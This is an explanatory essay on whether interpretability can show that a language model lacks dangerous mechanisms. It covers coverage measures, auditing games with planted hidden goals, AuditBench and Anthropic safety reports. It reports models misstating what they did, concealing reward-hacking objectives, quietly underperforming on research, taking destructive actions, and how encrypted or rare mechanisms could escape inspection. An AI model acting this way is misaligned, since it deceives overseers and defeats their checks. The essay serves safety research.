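The team's announcement of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* calls the approach "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". But Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, report poor results from using it on one weight matrix of Gemma-2-2B. They showed a language model four texts on which a subcomponent was active and one from a different subcomponent. The language model picked out the odd one 20% of the time, the rate expected from guessing. Their own method, which ties each part of the weights to a feature in the activations, scored 62%.

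The developers of a competing method ran this comparison, so the older method might do better with more careful tuning. They tested only one matrix in each of three models, and their method drops the requirement about removing parts in any combination.

### Training networks to have short descriptions

Researchers can also train a network to be easier to describe. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections to trace.

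They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, such as whether to close a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could reach a loss of 0.15 (roughly an 86% probability for the right answer) with the rest of the model fixed at its average values. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary dense model with the same overall loss.

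The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another registers which type it is, and an attention head copies the type to the end of the text. But the circuit's main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so even this explanation leaves out 32 of them.

Another circuit led to a correct prediction about new inputs. The model averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, and the result determines whether it closes one list or two. Gao and colleagues therefore expected that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close only one list when it should close two.

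These models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues therefore don't expect them to match the most capable models. The team also spent about a day interpreting each of three circuits, which it had chosen because they looked simple.

*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (2026) replicates the main results on simple English stories, but gives several lines of evidence that the extraction method produces circuits that differ from the model's true computation.

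In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked how much of a weight-sparse transformer people can describe without choosing a task first. They removed one nonzero weight at a time and had a language model write a short rule for where the weight matters. A rule passed if, on new text, restoring the weight only where the rule applied undid at least 75% of the damage from removing it, and restoring it everywhere else undid at most 25%.

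In the OpenAI model, 15% of the sampled weights reliably passed. In a pair of models trained on simple stories, the figures were 9.6% for the sparse one and 1.5% for the dense one. In Pythia-70m, an ordinary small language model, the figure was 0.4%. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim leave out weights that are zero, which make up about 99% of the OpenAI model. Counting those as explained would raise its coverage to over 99%.

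The low figures for dense models suggest that single weights are the wrong unit for describing ordinary networks. Those networks could still use similar mechanisms in a more tangled form, and Gao and colleagues found some evidence that they do. Long lists also fooled dense models of similar ability. They then trained a sparse model alongside a four-layer dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to output the other type. The effect was weaker on a second task.

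Results from two tasks in one small model can't show that large dense networks contain equally simple circuits. Gao and colleagues suggest that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

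## Whether a partial account can show that a danger is absent

A safety assessment often depends on what a network does not contain, such as a mechanism for deceiving its users. The measures of coverage described so far apply only to what researchers have explained, and it isn't obvious that any of them can support a claim that the network lacks something.

In 2022, Anthropic researchers working on toy models of superposition suggested a way to support the claim that a danger is absent from a network. If people could list every feature in the network, they could make statements about all of them, for instance that no feature for deception takes part in certain circuits. This approach came to be known as enumerative safety, according to *Securing the Future of GenAI* (2024).

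In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) explains why it would be valuable to show that a danger is absent. People want to be able to say that a model will never lie, but machine learning is normally concerned with average performance on familiar kinds of input. "Never" also covers the worst case, on inputs unlike any in the training data. Olah called the idea of reaching such a guarantee by listing features "vague" and "highly speculative", and said it had a significant chance of failing.

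Nobody has such a list for any large model, which suggests a simple argument:

1. To say that a network has no dangerous mechanism is to say something about all its mechanisms.
2. Present methods account for only some of them.
3. The remainder could include a dangerous one.

If all three premises are true, present methods haven't shown that any large network is free of dangerous mechanisms. The conclusion is modest, since it doesn't imply that a network is dangerous or even that it probably is. (How much a clean inspection should reassure us is a separate question.)

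### Does a claim of absence have to cover everything?

One example can prove that a mechanism exists, but proving that it is absent requires ruling out every candidate. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how much more work it takes to prove absence. They studied seven language models on simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital, and looked for the smallest number of attention heads that could carry the answer. To test a set of heads, they replaced its outputs with those from a second prompt that had a different answer. The set passed if this made the model switch to the second answer more than 90% of the time.

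Showing that no single head passed took about 1,000 of these interventions per model. Showing that no pair passed took between 100,000 and 300,000, or about two per pair. The models had up to 576 heads, which form 165,600 pairs and about 32 million trios. Ruling out every trio at the same rate would take nearly 60 million interventions.

The researchers nevertheless confirmed all 118 claims of this kind that they tested, with at most a 5% chance of error on each, without needing to understand what most of the heads do. The first premise is therefore too strong. A claim of absence has to cover every mechanism in some stated class, but the class can be much smaller than the whole network. It might include only mechanisms above a certain size, or only those active on certain inputs.

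A network's design can rule out some dangers without any interpretability research. The small network that picks the largest of four numbers can only output a number from 0 to 63, so it can't write a phishing email, whatever its weights are. A chatbot can output any text, so its design rules out much less.

The narrower claims have their own gaps. He and colleagues measured success rates on random prompts, so a pair of heads that carried the answer on only one prompt in a million would have counted as failing. The number of interventions needed also rises steeply near the threshold, with the inverse square of the distance from it. Ruling out a set that works 89% of the time takes roughly 100 times as many interventions as ruling out one that works 80% of the time. The Anthropic researchers hoped that a complete list of features would also help with "unknown unknowns", dangers that nobody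 had thought to look for, but this test can't do that because it searches for one known behaviour.

A complete list of features might not be enough either. A model trained on text about fraud has to represent fraud somehow. Templeton and colleagues found features for deception and power-seeking in Claude 3 Sonnet, but thought that the mere existence of these features shouldn't change anyone's view of how dangerous the model was. They said a satisfactory analysis would probably involve the circuits that the features take part in. That is a much bigger job, since their largest SAE had about 12 million live latents, which form about 72 trillion pairs. Listing features would also miss anything in the network that isn't a feature. The essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* argues that the strong versions of the view behind this strategy are probably false.

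### Unfinished work and rival explanations

Hardly anyone disputes the second premise, that accounts are incomplete. Even Cammarata's claim that researchers can understand most neurons leaves some out. There is more disagreement about why, and the reason matters because it determines whether more research would help.

The most ordinary reason for a gap is that the work is unfinished. When Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of the London boroughs, a larger SAE would probably have found more. If all gaps were like this, the argument against relying on a partial account would weaken every year and might eventually fail.

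A second reason is that several explanations can fit the same network equally well, so even a complete one might be wrong. Statisticians call this non-identifiability. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for it in a network small enough to search exhaustively. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or" (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

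A network can compute XOR in more than one way. It could check that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true, or it could check whether the first is true without the second or the second without the first. The researchers looked for groups of neurons that behaved like the steps of each method, including when they changed the neurons' activations. They found perfect matches for both methods, in a total of 159 different arrangements.

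They also worked in the opposite direction, first finding circuits that could compute XOR on their own and then interpreting the neurons as logic gates. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of about 536 valid interpretations each, for a total of 45,543 explanations of a network with six hidden neurons. Most were incompatible with one another.

When the researchers trained other networks on single logic gates, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 with five. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of interpretations, up to about four gates. That gives some hope that large models have fewer interpretations, since they have to do many things with the same neurons. But when the researchers trained a bigger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

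The evidence on whether such ambiguities matter in language models is mixed. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from five models for the task of copying a repeated sequence, changing only how common the tokens were. The circuits had different connections but seemed to do the same computation. Connections found with common tokens also helped with rare ones, and in all but the smallest model, a shared core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. By contrast, *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found that the circuits it studied were not functionally interchangeable. It hardly matters for safety which of several rival circuits researchers report if they all do the same computation, but if they don't, one may include a dangerous step that another lacks.

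Real redundancy can look much the same. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked small language models two-step questions, such as one about *The Lion King* whose answer is "Scar". Copying the activations of 12 neurons from a simpler question, whose answer is "Simba", made the models prefer "Simba". Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the preferred answer, two non-overlapping subsets could each change it alone. This was more common when the model had been less confident (13 of 15 cases, against 4 of 13), though Yavuz chose the confidence threshold after seeing some of the results.

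Both subsets may contribute all the time, with either one enough to determine the output. In that case the explanations don't conflict, but finding one subset still doesn't rule out others.

More access to a network can settle some of these questions. In a study by He and colleagues, two small networks, one with feedback loops and one without, had outputs that matched exactly at a chosen delay, so no amount of testing those outputs could tell them apart. Recording one internal unit distinguished them at odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials. Méloux and colleagues, however, already had access to everything in their XOR network, so their problem was that the standards for a good explanation were too loose. One remedy they discuss is to require an explanation to account for every part of the network, or to give a causal reason for leaving a part out. Low coverage is therefore probably one source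 of the ambiguity.

Another, more relaxed response is to accept any explanation that helps people predict and control the network. This is reasonable for an engineer fixing a known fault. It is less helpful for showing that a danger is absent, because two explanations can lead to the same predictions for every tested input but different predictions for an untested one.

### Too complicated for a short account

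Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that anyone could condense an advanced model's behaviour into a paragraph. The model's weights take up terabytes and a paragraph takes up about a kilobyte, so this would mean shrinking it by a factor of about a billion. If this were possible, they argue, the model itself could probably be far smaller. Condensing also tends to remove the edge cases, which are often where the risks are.

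A 2023 DeepMind study examined Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. After months of work, the researchers found a group of components that seemed to be involved in one task. These components did worse when the task's format changed slightly, so other parts of the model must have been involved too.

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, answered an earlier version of this objection. They point out that researchers look for patterns, and that a pattern may involve many parameters and recur many times, which makes the network much less complicated than its size suggests. Olah similarly compares a network to a large database, which people can understand despite its many entries because it is organised. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, go further and argue that networks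 contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract.

Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, adds that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists haven't given up on understanding. But Potts also concedes that interpretability has not come close to making AI safer. When GPT-4o began to flatter its users excessively, people noticed the problem from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the model's training and instructions, without needing to find a circuit as far as the public knows.

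The replies make a good case that people can learn how a network usually works. They make a weaker case that a danger is absent, because a dangerous mechanism may be an exception to the network's recurring patterns.

However, the kilobyte limit seems too strict for a claim of absence, which can be a single sentence even if the evidence for it is enormous. Mathematicians accept that four colours are enough for any map, although the proof relies on computer calculations too long for a person to follow. A computer could similarly check the details of a proof about a network. Olah uses the four-colour proof to illustrate what many people find unsatisfying about automated interpretability, and also has the more practical worry that if one AI system audits another, people need a reason to trust the auditor.

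### What logic and computation rule out

People sometimes suggest that proving an AI system safe is logically impossible, usually citing Rice's theorem, which concerns computer programs in general. Suppose a checker could tell, for any program, whether it will ever print a certain password. We could then take a program that might run forever, turn off its normal output, and add a final line that prints the password. The new program would print the password only if the original finishes, so the checker could tell which programs finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do this for every program. Rice's theorem extends this impossibility to every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

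The theorem doesn't apply directly to a trained network. It rules out a single method that works on all programs, which is compatible with a proof about any particular one. A network with fixed weights also does a limited amount of calculation for each token, so we already know that it will finish. If its prompts have a maximum length, there are only finitely many of them, and someone could in principle try them all, as Gross and colleagues did for their small transformers. (An AI agent with unlimited memory and running time is more like an arbitrary program, but any fixed limit on both makes the number of cases finite again.)

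A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens. That number is finite but far too large to test every prompt, so the practical question is whether a cleverer method can make exhaustive testing unnecessary.

There is a partial answer for networks made of ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Once we know which neurons are on and which are off, the rest of the calculation is linear and easy to check. But 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰ possible on–off patterns, or about 10⁹⁰. Deciding exactly whether any input in a given range leads to a forbidden output is NP-complete, meaning it is at least as hard as every other problem whose solutions are quick to check. Running the network once is enough to prove that an input is bad, but with known exact methods, the time needed to prove that no bad input exists can grow exponentially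 with the number of neurons.

The limit is therefore the amount of computation required. It also describes the worst case over all possible networks, and a particular network may be much easier to check, especially if its makers trained it with checking in mind. Méloux and colleagues cite related results on the difficulty of finding circuits, and suggest that these may point to fundamental limits on interpretability. But nobody has yet shown that the networks people train are among the hardest cases.

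### Could the remainder be harmless?

The third premise would be false if the unexplained part of a network had too little influence to do any damage. Suppose someone proved that this part could raise the probability of a harmful reply by at most one in a billion on any prompt. That would be enough for most purposes, even if nobody knew what the unexplained part did.

A small average effect doesn't show that a danger is absent, since the effect on a few tokens can still be large. Bushnaq suggests that destroying 95% of GPT-4's circuits could leave its output mostly unchanged, because the other 5% might still get many of the most common predictions roughly right. A limit that holds on every input would be far better evidence, but such limits tend to be very loose, as they were in the shortest proofs about small transformers.

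Another objection is that a really dangerous mechanism would be too big to miss. To deceive people over a long period, a model would have to track what they know, predict how they will react and choose when to act, which could take many components. If it took ten, and researchers had an independent 60% chance of having explained each one, the chance that they had missed all ten would be 0.4¹⁰, or about one in 10,000.

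This calculation is weak because it assumes independence. Tools that favour common or simple features will tend to miss the same kinds of component repeatedly, such as the parity feature in the toy network that Lampinen and colleagues studied. Researchers also have to recognise a dangerous component when they find it. A component that predicts people's reactions wouldn't look suspicious, because a model needs to make such predictions to write a novel or give tactful advice.

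The dangerous part of a network may be only a small addition to ordinary machinery. He and colleagues studied five models that refused between 65% and 91% of a set of harmful requests. When they removed a single direction from each model's residual stream, no model refused more than 1.4%. The models already had the knowledge needed to answer the requests, and one direction largely determined whether they used it. Because the researchers made this change themselves, the result doesn't show that training would produce a dangerous switch of this kind, but it does show that a large change in behaviour can depend on something small.

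### Computing with encrypted data

In an even more extreme case, a mechanism could be large and active but have activations that look like noise. Lampinen and colleagues use homomorphic encryption, which is calculation on encrypted data, to show that this can happen in a computer.

A toy version, which can only multiply, encrypts a number by cubing it, dividing by 33 and keeping the remainder. The number 2 becomes 8, and 4 becomes 31. Multiplying these encrypted numbers gives 248, which leaves a remainder of 17 when divided by 33. To decrypt 17, the scheme raises it to the seventh power and again keeps the remainder after dividing by 33, which gives 8, the product of 2 and 4. Someone who saw only 8, 31 and 17 would have little reason to suspect that the computer had multiplied 2 by 4.

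Real schemes use far larger numbers and can carry out any calculation built from addition and multiplication. Every intermediate result stays encrypted, so a probe that looks for a simple pattern in the data will find nothing, even though the system is doing an orderly calculation.

The example shows that if researchers look for a plan in a network's activations and find no readable trace of one, the network may still be computing a plan. This is true even if they have recorded every activation.

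Homomorphic encryption tells us much less about what trained networks are likely to do. Cryptographers design these schemes to resist decoding, whereas ordinary training rewards a network only for its outputs. The schemes are also too slow for many practical uses, and Lampinen and colleagues suggest that similar computational demands may push learning systems towards simpler representations. They note that separately trained systems often end up with similar representations, which such pressures could explain. The similarity could also mean only that the systems share the easiest features and differ in the harder ones.

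A network could act on an encrypted plan only after the plan was decrypted, which in the toy example means raising 17 to the seventh power. If the network does this itself, its weights contain the decryption method, and a researcher with full access could in principle find it. Finding the mechanism is harder if somebody deliberately builds it to be hidden and keeps the key, supplying it in a prompt only when they want the mechanism to work.

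## Weighing the unexplained part in a safety judgement

An inspection that can't prove a network safe may still be a reason to worry less about it. How much less depends on the inspection's detection probability, the chance that it would find a dangerous mechanism if the network had one.

A problem that researchers find in a network is evidence even if they have explained little of the network. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a published report on how the developer tested the model, gives an example. An early snapshot of the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and told the user that one version "wins decisively" in its runs, although it had no way to run code. Researchers used a natural language autoencoder to turn the model's activations at that point into written descriptions, which referred to an invented experiment. Anyone reading the transcript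 could have worked out that the claim was false, but the activations also suggest that it wasn't an honest mistake. They would suggest this whether researchers had explained 5% or 95% of the rest of the model.

False alarms undermine a finding more than low coverage does. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 models are dangerous, and an inspection flags 25 of them along with 9 (1%) of the 900 safe models. A flagged model then has a 25/34, or 74%, chance of being dangerous. If the inspection flagged 10% of the safe models instead, the chance would be only 22%.

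### The value of finding nothing

Let p be the chance that a model is dangerous before anyone inspects it, and d the detection probability. If the inspection never raises a false alarm, then:

chance of danger after a clean result = p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

The numerator is the chance that a model is dangerous and passes anyway, and the denominator is the chance that a model passes at all. With p = 0.1 and d = 0.25, 100 of every 1,000 models are dangerous, and the inspection catches 25 of them and misses 75. The 900 safe models also pass, so the chance that a passing model is dangerous is 75/975, or 7.7%. With d = 0.9, 10 dangerous models pass and the chance is 10/910, or 1.1%.

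False alarms make a clean result less reassuring too. If the inspection with d = 0.25 also flagged a fifth of the safe models, only 720 of them would pass, and the chance of danger after a clean result would be 75/795, or 9.4%, barely below the 10% we started with.

In 2025, the Anthropic researchers who traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku applied this kind of reasoning to their own method. They thought it very likely to miss important safety-relevant computation. If they looked for problems and found none, they wrote, the result would probably justify only a "very modest update" in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. They didn't put a number on d, but a fall from 10% to 7.7% would fit that description. (Their success on about a quarter of prompts isn't an estimate of d, because it measures how often they could explain an answer.)

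### Why coverage is a poor guide to detection

Barez and colleagues imagine a team that examines 30% of a model's computations and reports finding no deception circuit. Such a circuit could still be in the other 70%. In this example, d would be 30% only if the circuit was equally likely to be anywhere in the model's computations and the team was certain to recognise it.

Dangerous mechanisms may well be in the remainder more often than chance would suggest, because present tools tend to miss whatever is rare or, like parity in the toy network, complicated. Suppose that coverage is c, and that any given unexplained mechanism is k times as likely to be the dangerous one as any given explained mechanism. If researchers always recognise a dangerous mechanism once they have explained it, then:

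d = c / (c + k(1 − c))

Here is what that means for a model with a 10% chance of being dangerous before the inspection:

| Coverage (c) | Relative risk of unexplained mechanisms (k) | Detection probability (d) | Chance of danger after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 90% | 1.1% |
| 90% | 9 | 50% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 27 | 25% | 7.7% |
| 5% | 1/20 | 51% | 5.1% |

The values of k are invented, and the real value is unknown. In the third row, researchers have explained nine-tenths of the model, but the inspection is still worth very little. The last row shows that coverage can also understate an inspection's value. Researchers who know where to look might explain only a twentieth of a model and still have an even chance of finding the problem.

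Besides knowing where to look, researchers need to recognise what they find. In another example from Barez and colleagues, a safety team picks the 1,000 SAE features that seem most relevant to malicious behaviour, finds that none of them contributes to deception, and concludes that the model has become safer. But features with harmless-sounding descriptions, which the team never checked, can also contribute to deception. If researchers would recognise a dangerous mechanism only half the time, every detection probability in the table should be halved.

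Explanations can also be wrong. Barez and colleagues describe how researchers explained the algorithm that small networks learn for a type of algebra problem. A second group argued that this explanation was incomplete and proposed another, and a third group showed that both were incomplete. These were simple networks that people had studied closely, so some of what counts as explained in a large model is probably wrong too.

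### Planting problems to see who finds them

A more direct way to estimate d is to plant a problem in a model and ask people who don't know what it is to find it. Researchers call this an auditing game. In the best-known one, Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to have the objective of reward hacking, which means getting high scores by exploiting flaws in how answers are graded, and to conceal this objective. Three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective.

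One of the teams' methods was to have the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, which can bring out things it has learned not to reveal as an assistant. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that some of the successful teams used interpretability tools productively.

Three of the four teams found the problem, a rate of 75%, but with so few attempts the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 19% to 99%. For a model with a 10% prior chance of being dangerous, a clean result could therefore leave a chance anywhere from about 8% to less than 0.1%. All four teams also examined the same model, so the result is some evidence of how much teams differ, but very little evidence of how often a team would find a different problem.

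Later exercises used more problems. In a February 2026 report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic describes an automated auditing agent that looked for ten quirks researchers had given Claude 3.5 Sonnet through special instructions. The agent found seven. One of the three it missed was quietly holding back on research tasks, which is easy to mistake for a lack of ability. In another exercise, a person working with an auditing agent picked out three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and did not flag two harmless ones. The sabotaging models had not been trained in concealment, so they were probably easier to catch.

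Anthropic concluded that its methods catch at least the large majority of the concerning behaviours it studied, in models weaker than Opus 4.6. This fairly summarises the results, but there are too few results to establish a high detection probability. To be 95% confident that the detection probability, d, is at least 0.9, auditors would need to find 29 planted problems in a row, because an auditor with a true rate of 0.9 has about a 5% chance of doing that. For a detection probability of 0.999, they would need about 3,000 in a row.

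### A benchmark with 56 models

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) provide much more data in *AuditBench*. They trained copies of the open model Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, or cheating on impossible programming problems by writing code that works only on the test cases. They trained each behaviour in two ways, using either example conversations or invented documents describing it. They also used two methods of training the models not to confess, which makes 56 models.

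The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could chat with the target model and, in most runs, use one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if any of them was right. Each combination of target model and tool had 16 runs.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool, which had a second language model write many texts for the target to continue outside the usual chat format, raised this to 58%. The target's training mattered just as much. Across all the tools, the average success rate was 51% for the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. It was 22% for the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training.

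Tools that look inside the model were less useful than the best prompting tools. In the easiest group of models, they raised the agent's average success rate from 40% to 47%. Among models with the stronger training against confessing, the agent did slightly worse with them than without. They helped more in some cases. With one model that was selectively sceptical of AI regulation, SAE latents about regulation led the agent to ask the right questions, and it succeeded in 8 of 16 runs instead of 1, though it succeeded in 15 of 16 with the text-continuation tool.

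Sheshadri and colleagues also found that an agent could fail to work out what the right evidence meant even when a tool revealed it. In the model that cheated on programming problems, the SAE had latents for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about coding and puzzles and did not find the cheating. If a tool reveals relevant evidence in 80% of cases and the auditor draws the right conclusion from it half the time, d is 40%.

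The probability that a real audit would detect a problem could be higher or lower than these success rates. The agent knew that every model had a planted behaviour, so it never had to decide whether anything was wrong, and only one of its ten guesses had to be right. An auditor of a real model has neither advantage. But the agent was a small model working with 25,000 tokens, which is far less effort than a developer would put into a serious investigation.

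### Are planted problems like natural ones?

In some ways planted problems are probably easier to find. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that theirs came from narrow extra training, which earlier research found changes a small, interpretable part of what a model represents. A problem that developed gradually over the whole of training might be more spread out.

A planted problem may also be active far more often than a natural one. Anthropic's circuit-tracing researchers examined a model with a hidden goal of exploiting biases in its grading system. To their surprise, features for those biases were active in every conversation between a user and the assistant, even when the biases were irrelevant, so an auditor could have seen them in almost any transcript. If a natural problem showed up in one conversation in 10,000, a random sample of 500 transcripts would have only about a 5% chance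 of including it.

In other ways, planted problems are harder to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models not to confess to the planted behaviour, but before that training many of the models readily admitted to it when asked. A model with a natural problem might have had no such training, so asking it could be enough to find the problem.

The most natural examples in the Opus 4.6 report are four versions of Claude Sonnet 4 that became misaligned through realistic variants of Anthropic's normal training. An automated audit rated all four as less aligned than comparable models without the problem. A brief manual review found deception in each that was serious enough to trigger a major investigation. The review also found milder concerning behaviour in all four comparison models, which resulted from how Anthropic had trained them. A false-alarm rate is hard to measure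 when no model is entirely free of problems.

In both kinds of exercise, researchers can only plant problems they have thought of, and adding more models won't fix that. Anthropic also had not repeated all its exercises on its most capable models, which it considers the most likely to be able to evade detection.

### How much should interpretability be expected to do?

In April 2025 Amodei said Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. The longer-term aim was a check-up for AI, like an MRI scan, with a high probability of revealing a wide range of faults. Amodei was willing to bet strongly that this would exist within five to ten years.

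Meeting the 2027 goal would be a great advance on present methods, but "most" could mean as little as 51%. If an inspection had that chance of finding a dangerous mechanism, a clean result would lower a 10% chance of danger to 5.2%. Such a result could justify further testing of a model, but few people would accept it as the main evidence that a very powerful system was safe.

In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, abandons an earlier belief that interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. Nanda agrees that a deceptive model could behave well whenever it is tested, but argues that interpretability also fails to meet the standard people set for behavioural tests. Nanda suggests that "highly reliable" might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophic outcome, and doubts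 that any current approach will achieve this for an AI much smarter than people. Interpretability should therefore be one safeguard among several, valuable mainly because its mistakes may differ from those of other methods.

A simple calculation supports this. Suppose that behavioural tests have a 60% chance of finding a dangerous mechanism, and interpretability has a 25% chance. Starting from a 10% chance of danger, clean behavioural tests alone would lower it to 4.3%. What a clean interpretability result adds depends on how far the two methods overlap:

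| What interpretability finds | Combined detection probability | Chance of danger after two clean results |
|---|---|---|
| Only problems that the tests also find | 60% | 4.3% |
| Problems independent of those the tests find | 70% | 3.2% |
| Only problems that the tests miss | 85% | 1.6% |

A weak method can be useful as a check, but only if it finds what the others miss. Nanda's team has since moved further in this direction. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda explains that the team no longer pursues a complete understanding of models and prefers work that researchers can test on practical tasks.

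The case for near-complete understanding is that it might make detection unnecessary. A commenter on Nanda's 2025 post proposed that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part. Any deceptive circuit in the other 0.1% would then have no effect, even if nobody had found it. This idea is stronger than enumerative safety because nobody would have to recognise the dangerous features.

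Present methods are far from making this practical, as GPT-4's loss of performance with a single SAE showed. Another commenter replied that no explanation so far accounted for more than about 20–50% of even the tiny parts of a model it was meant to explain. Nanda added that SAE reconstructions could bring in unexplained information through the exact strengths of the latents, so the part being run might not be fully understood. Nanda agreed that a stricter definition of understanding might solve this, but was mainly concerned about whether anyone could meet it.

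Barez and colleagues warn about a "complete understanding" trap, in which people delay useful systems while they wait for an explanation that may never arrive. They think partial understanding and strong behavioural safeguards may together be enough for ordinary AI services, though they make an exception for high-stakes uses. They are just as worried that people will believe a model is safe because researchers have analysed some of its circuits. They recommend that researchers state what fraction of the behaviours, features or computations they examined, and limit their conclusions accordingly. For example, a team could report that it found no deception circuit among the top 10% of components by estimated influence, without claiming that none exists.

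Stating the fraction would prevent the worst misunderstandings, but readers might mistake this measure of coverage for d, the detection probability. Reporting what share of deliberately planted problems was found would help more. Barez and colleagues seem to recognise this elsewhere, since they list recall, another name for d, as a priority for tools that audit models.

### What Anthropic's 2026 reports reveal

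Anthropic now includes internal analyses in its safety reports, so readers can check how much they cover. For Claude Opus 4.6, interpretability researchers spent several person-weeks on an open-ended investigation. Anthropic thought this investigation would likely, though not certainly, have caught coherent misaligned goals active in a broad variety of contexts. It did not think the investigation was likely to catch misalignment that appears only in particular contexts, unless the researchers had studied those contexts.

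This amounts to giving two detection probabilities in words, which is more informative than giving one. Suppose that each kind of misalignment had a 5% prior chance, and that d was 80% for the broad kind and 10% for the context-dependent kind. After a clean result, the total chance of misalignment would fall from 10% to 5.8%, and the context-dependent kind would account for about four-fifths of it, up from half. The result would change the relative likelihood of the two kinds more than it changed the total.

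The report doesn't say what share of the model the investigation covered. Anthropic acknowledges that interpretability can't yet fully explain a model's goals and reasoning, and treats the investigation as one piece of evidence alongside behavioural tests and monitoring.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) separately estimates the risk that a model will attempt something harmful and that the attempt will succeed. Internal analysis contributes to the first estimate. Anthropic writes that it is "further reassured" by its limited investigation of this kind on recent models, which seems about right for such evidence. Other safeguards may matter more. If a model has a 10% chance of attempting harm and safeguards stop 95% of attempts, the overall risk is 0.5%. A clean inspection with d = 0.25 would lower that to about 0.4%, while safeguards that stopped 99%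 of attempts would lower it to 0.1%.

Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview has a longer section on the model's internals. The card's table of contents lists large-scale monitoring of activations on transcripts from training and an analysis of overly aggressive actions. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an unofficial summary, the SAE was trained on a single layer about two-thirds of the way through the model and had latents for "strategic manipulation" and "security bypass", among others. Monitoring many transcripts would help detect rare behaviour, but an SAE on one layer can miss anything the model represents only in other layers.

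The most striking results in these reports reveal problems rather than rule out dangers. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. It also reported that the model's internal activity indicated it was aware that these actions were transgressive, which would have been hard to show from behaviour alone.

The September system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 shows the difference between explaining problems and searching for them. A Claude-based investigator used natural language autoencoders to look for places where the model's internal state differed from what it wrote. It found several patterns, including one in which the internal state seemed to represent an action as breaking a rule while the text described it as routine. Anthropic judged that none indicated a significant misalignment concern.

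However, the investigator looked at transcripts that behavioural monitoring had already flagged as concerning, so it could explain why the model misbehaved in those cases but was unlikely to discover a mechanism that left no sign in the model's behaviour. This is close to the first row in the table of overlapping methods. All the activations came from an early snapshot, so the results don't cover anything that later training added.

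Anthropic doesn't state how many transcripts the investigator read or what share of the model's computation the descriptions captured. The same card is much more exact about behavioural tests. It reports about 4,100 automated investigations of each model, and random samples of 500 and 300 transcripts that Anthropic checked for signs that the model was deliberately underperforming. Anthropic could easily publish similar figures for the internal analysis, along with the investigator's success rate on planted problems.

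Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because it had become less certain after recent incidents in which models misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations. It did not base the change on anything it had found inside the model.
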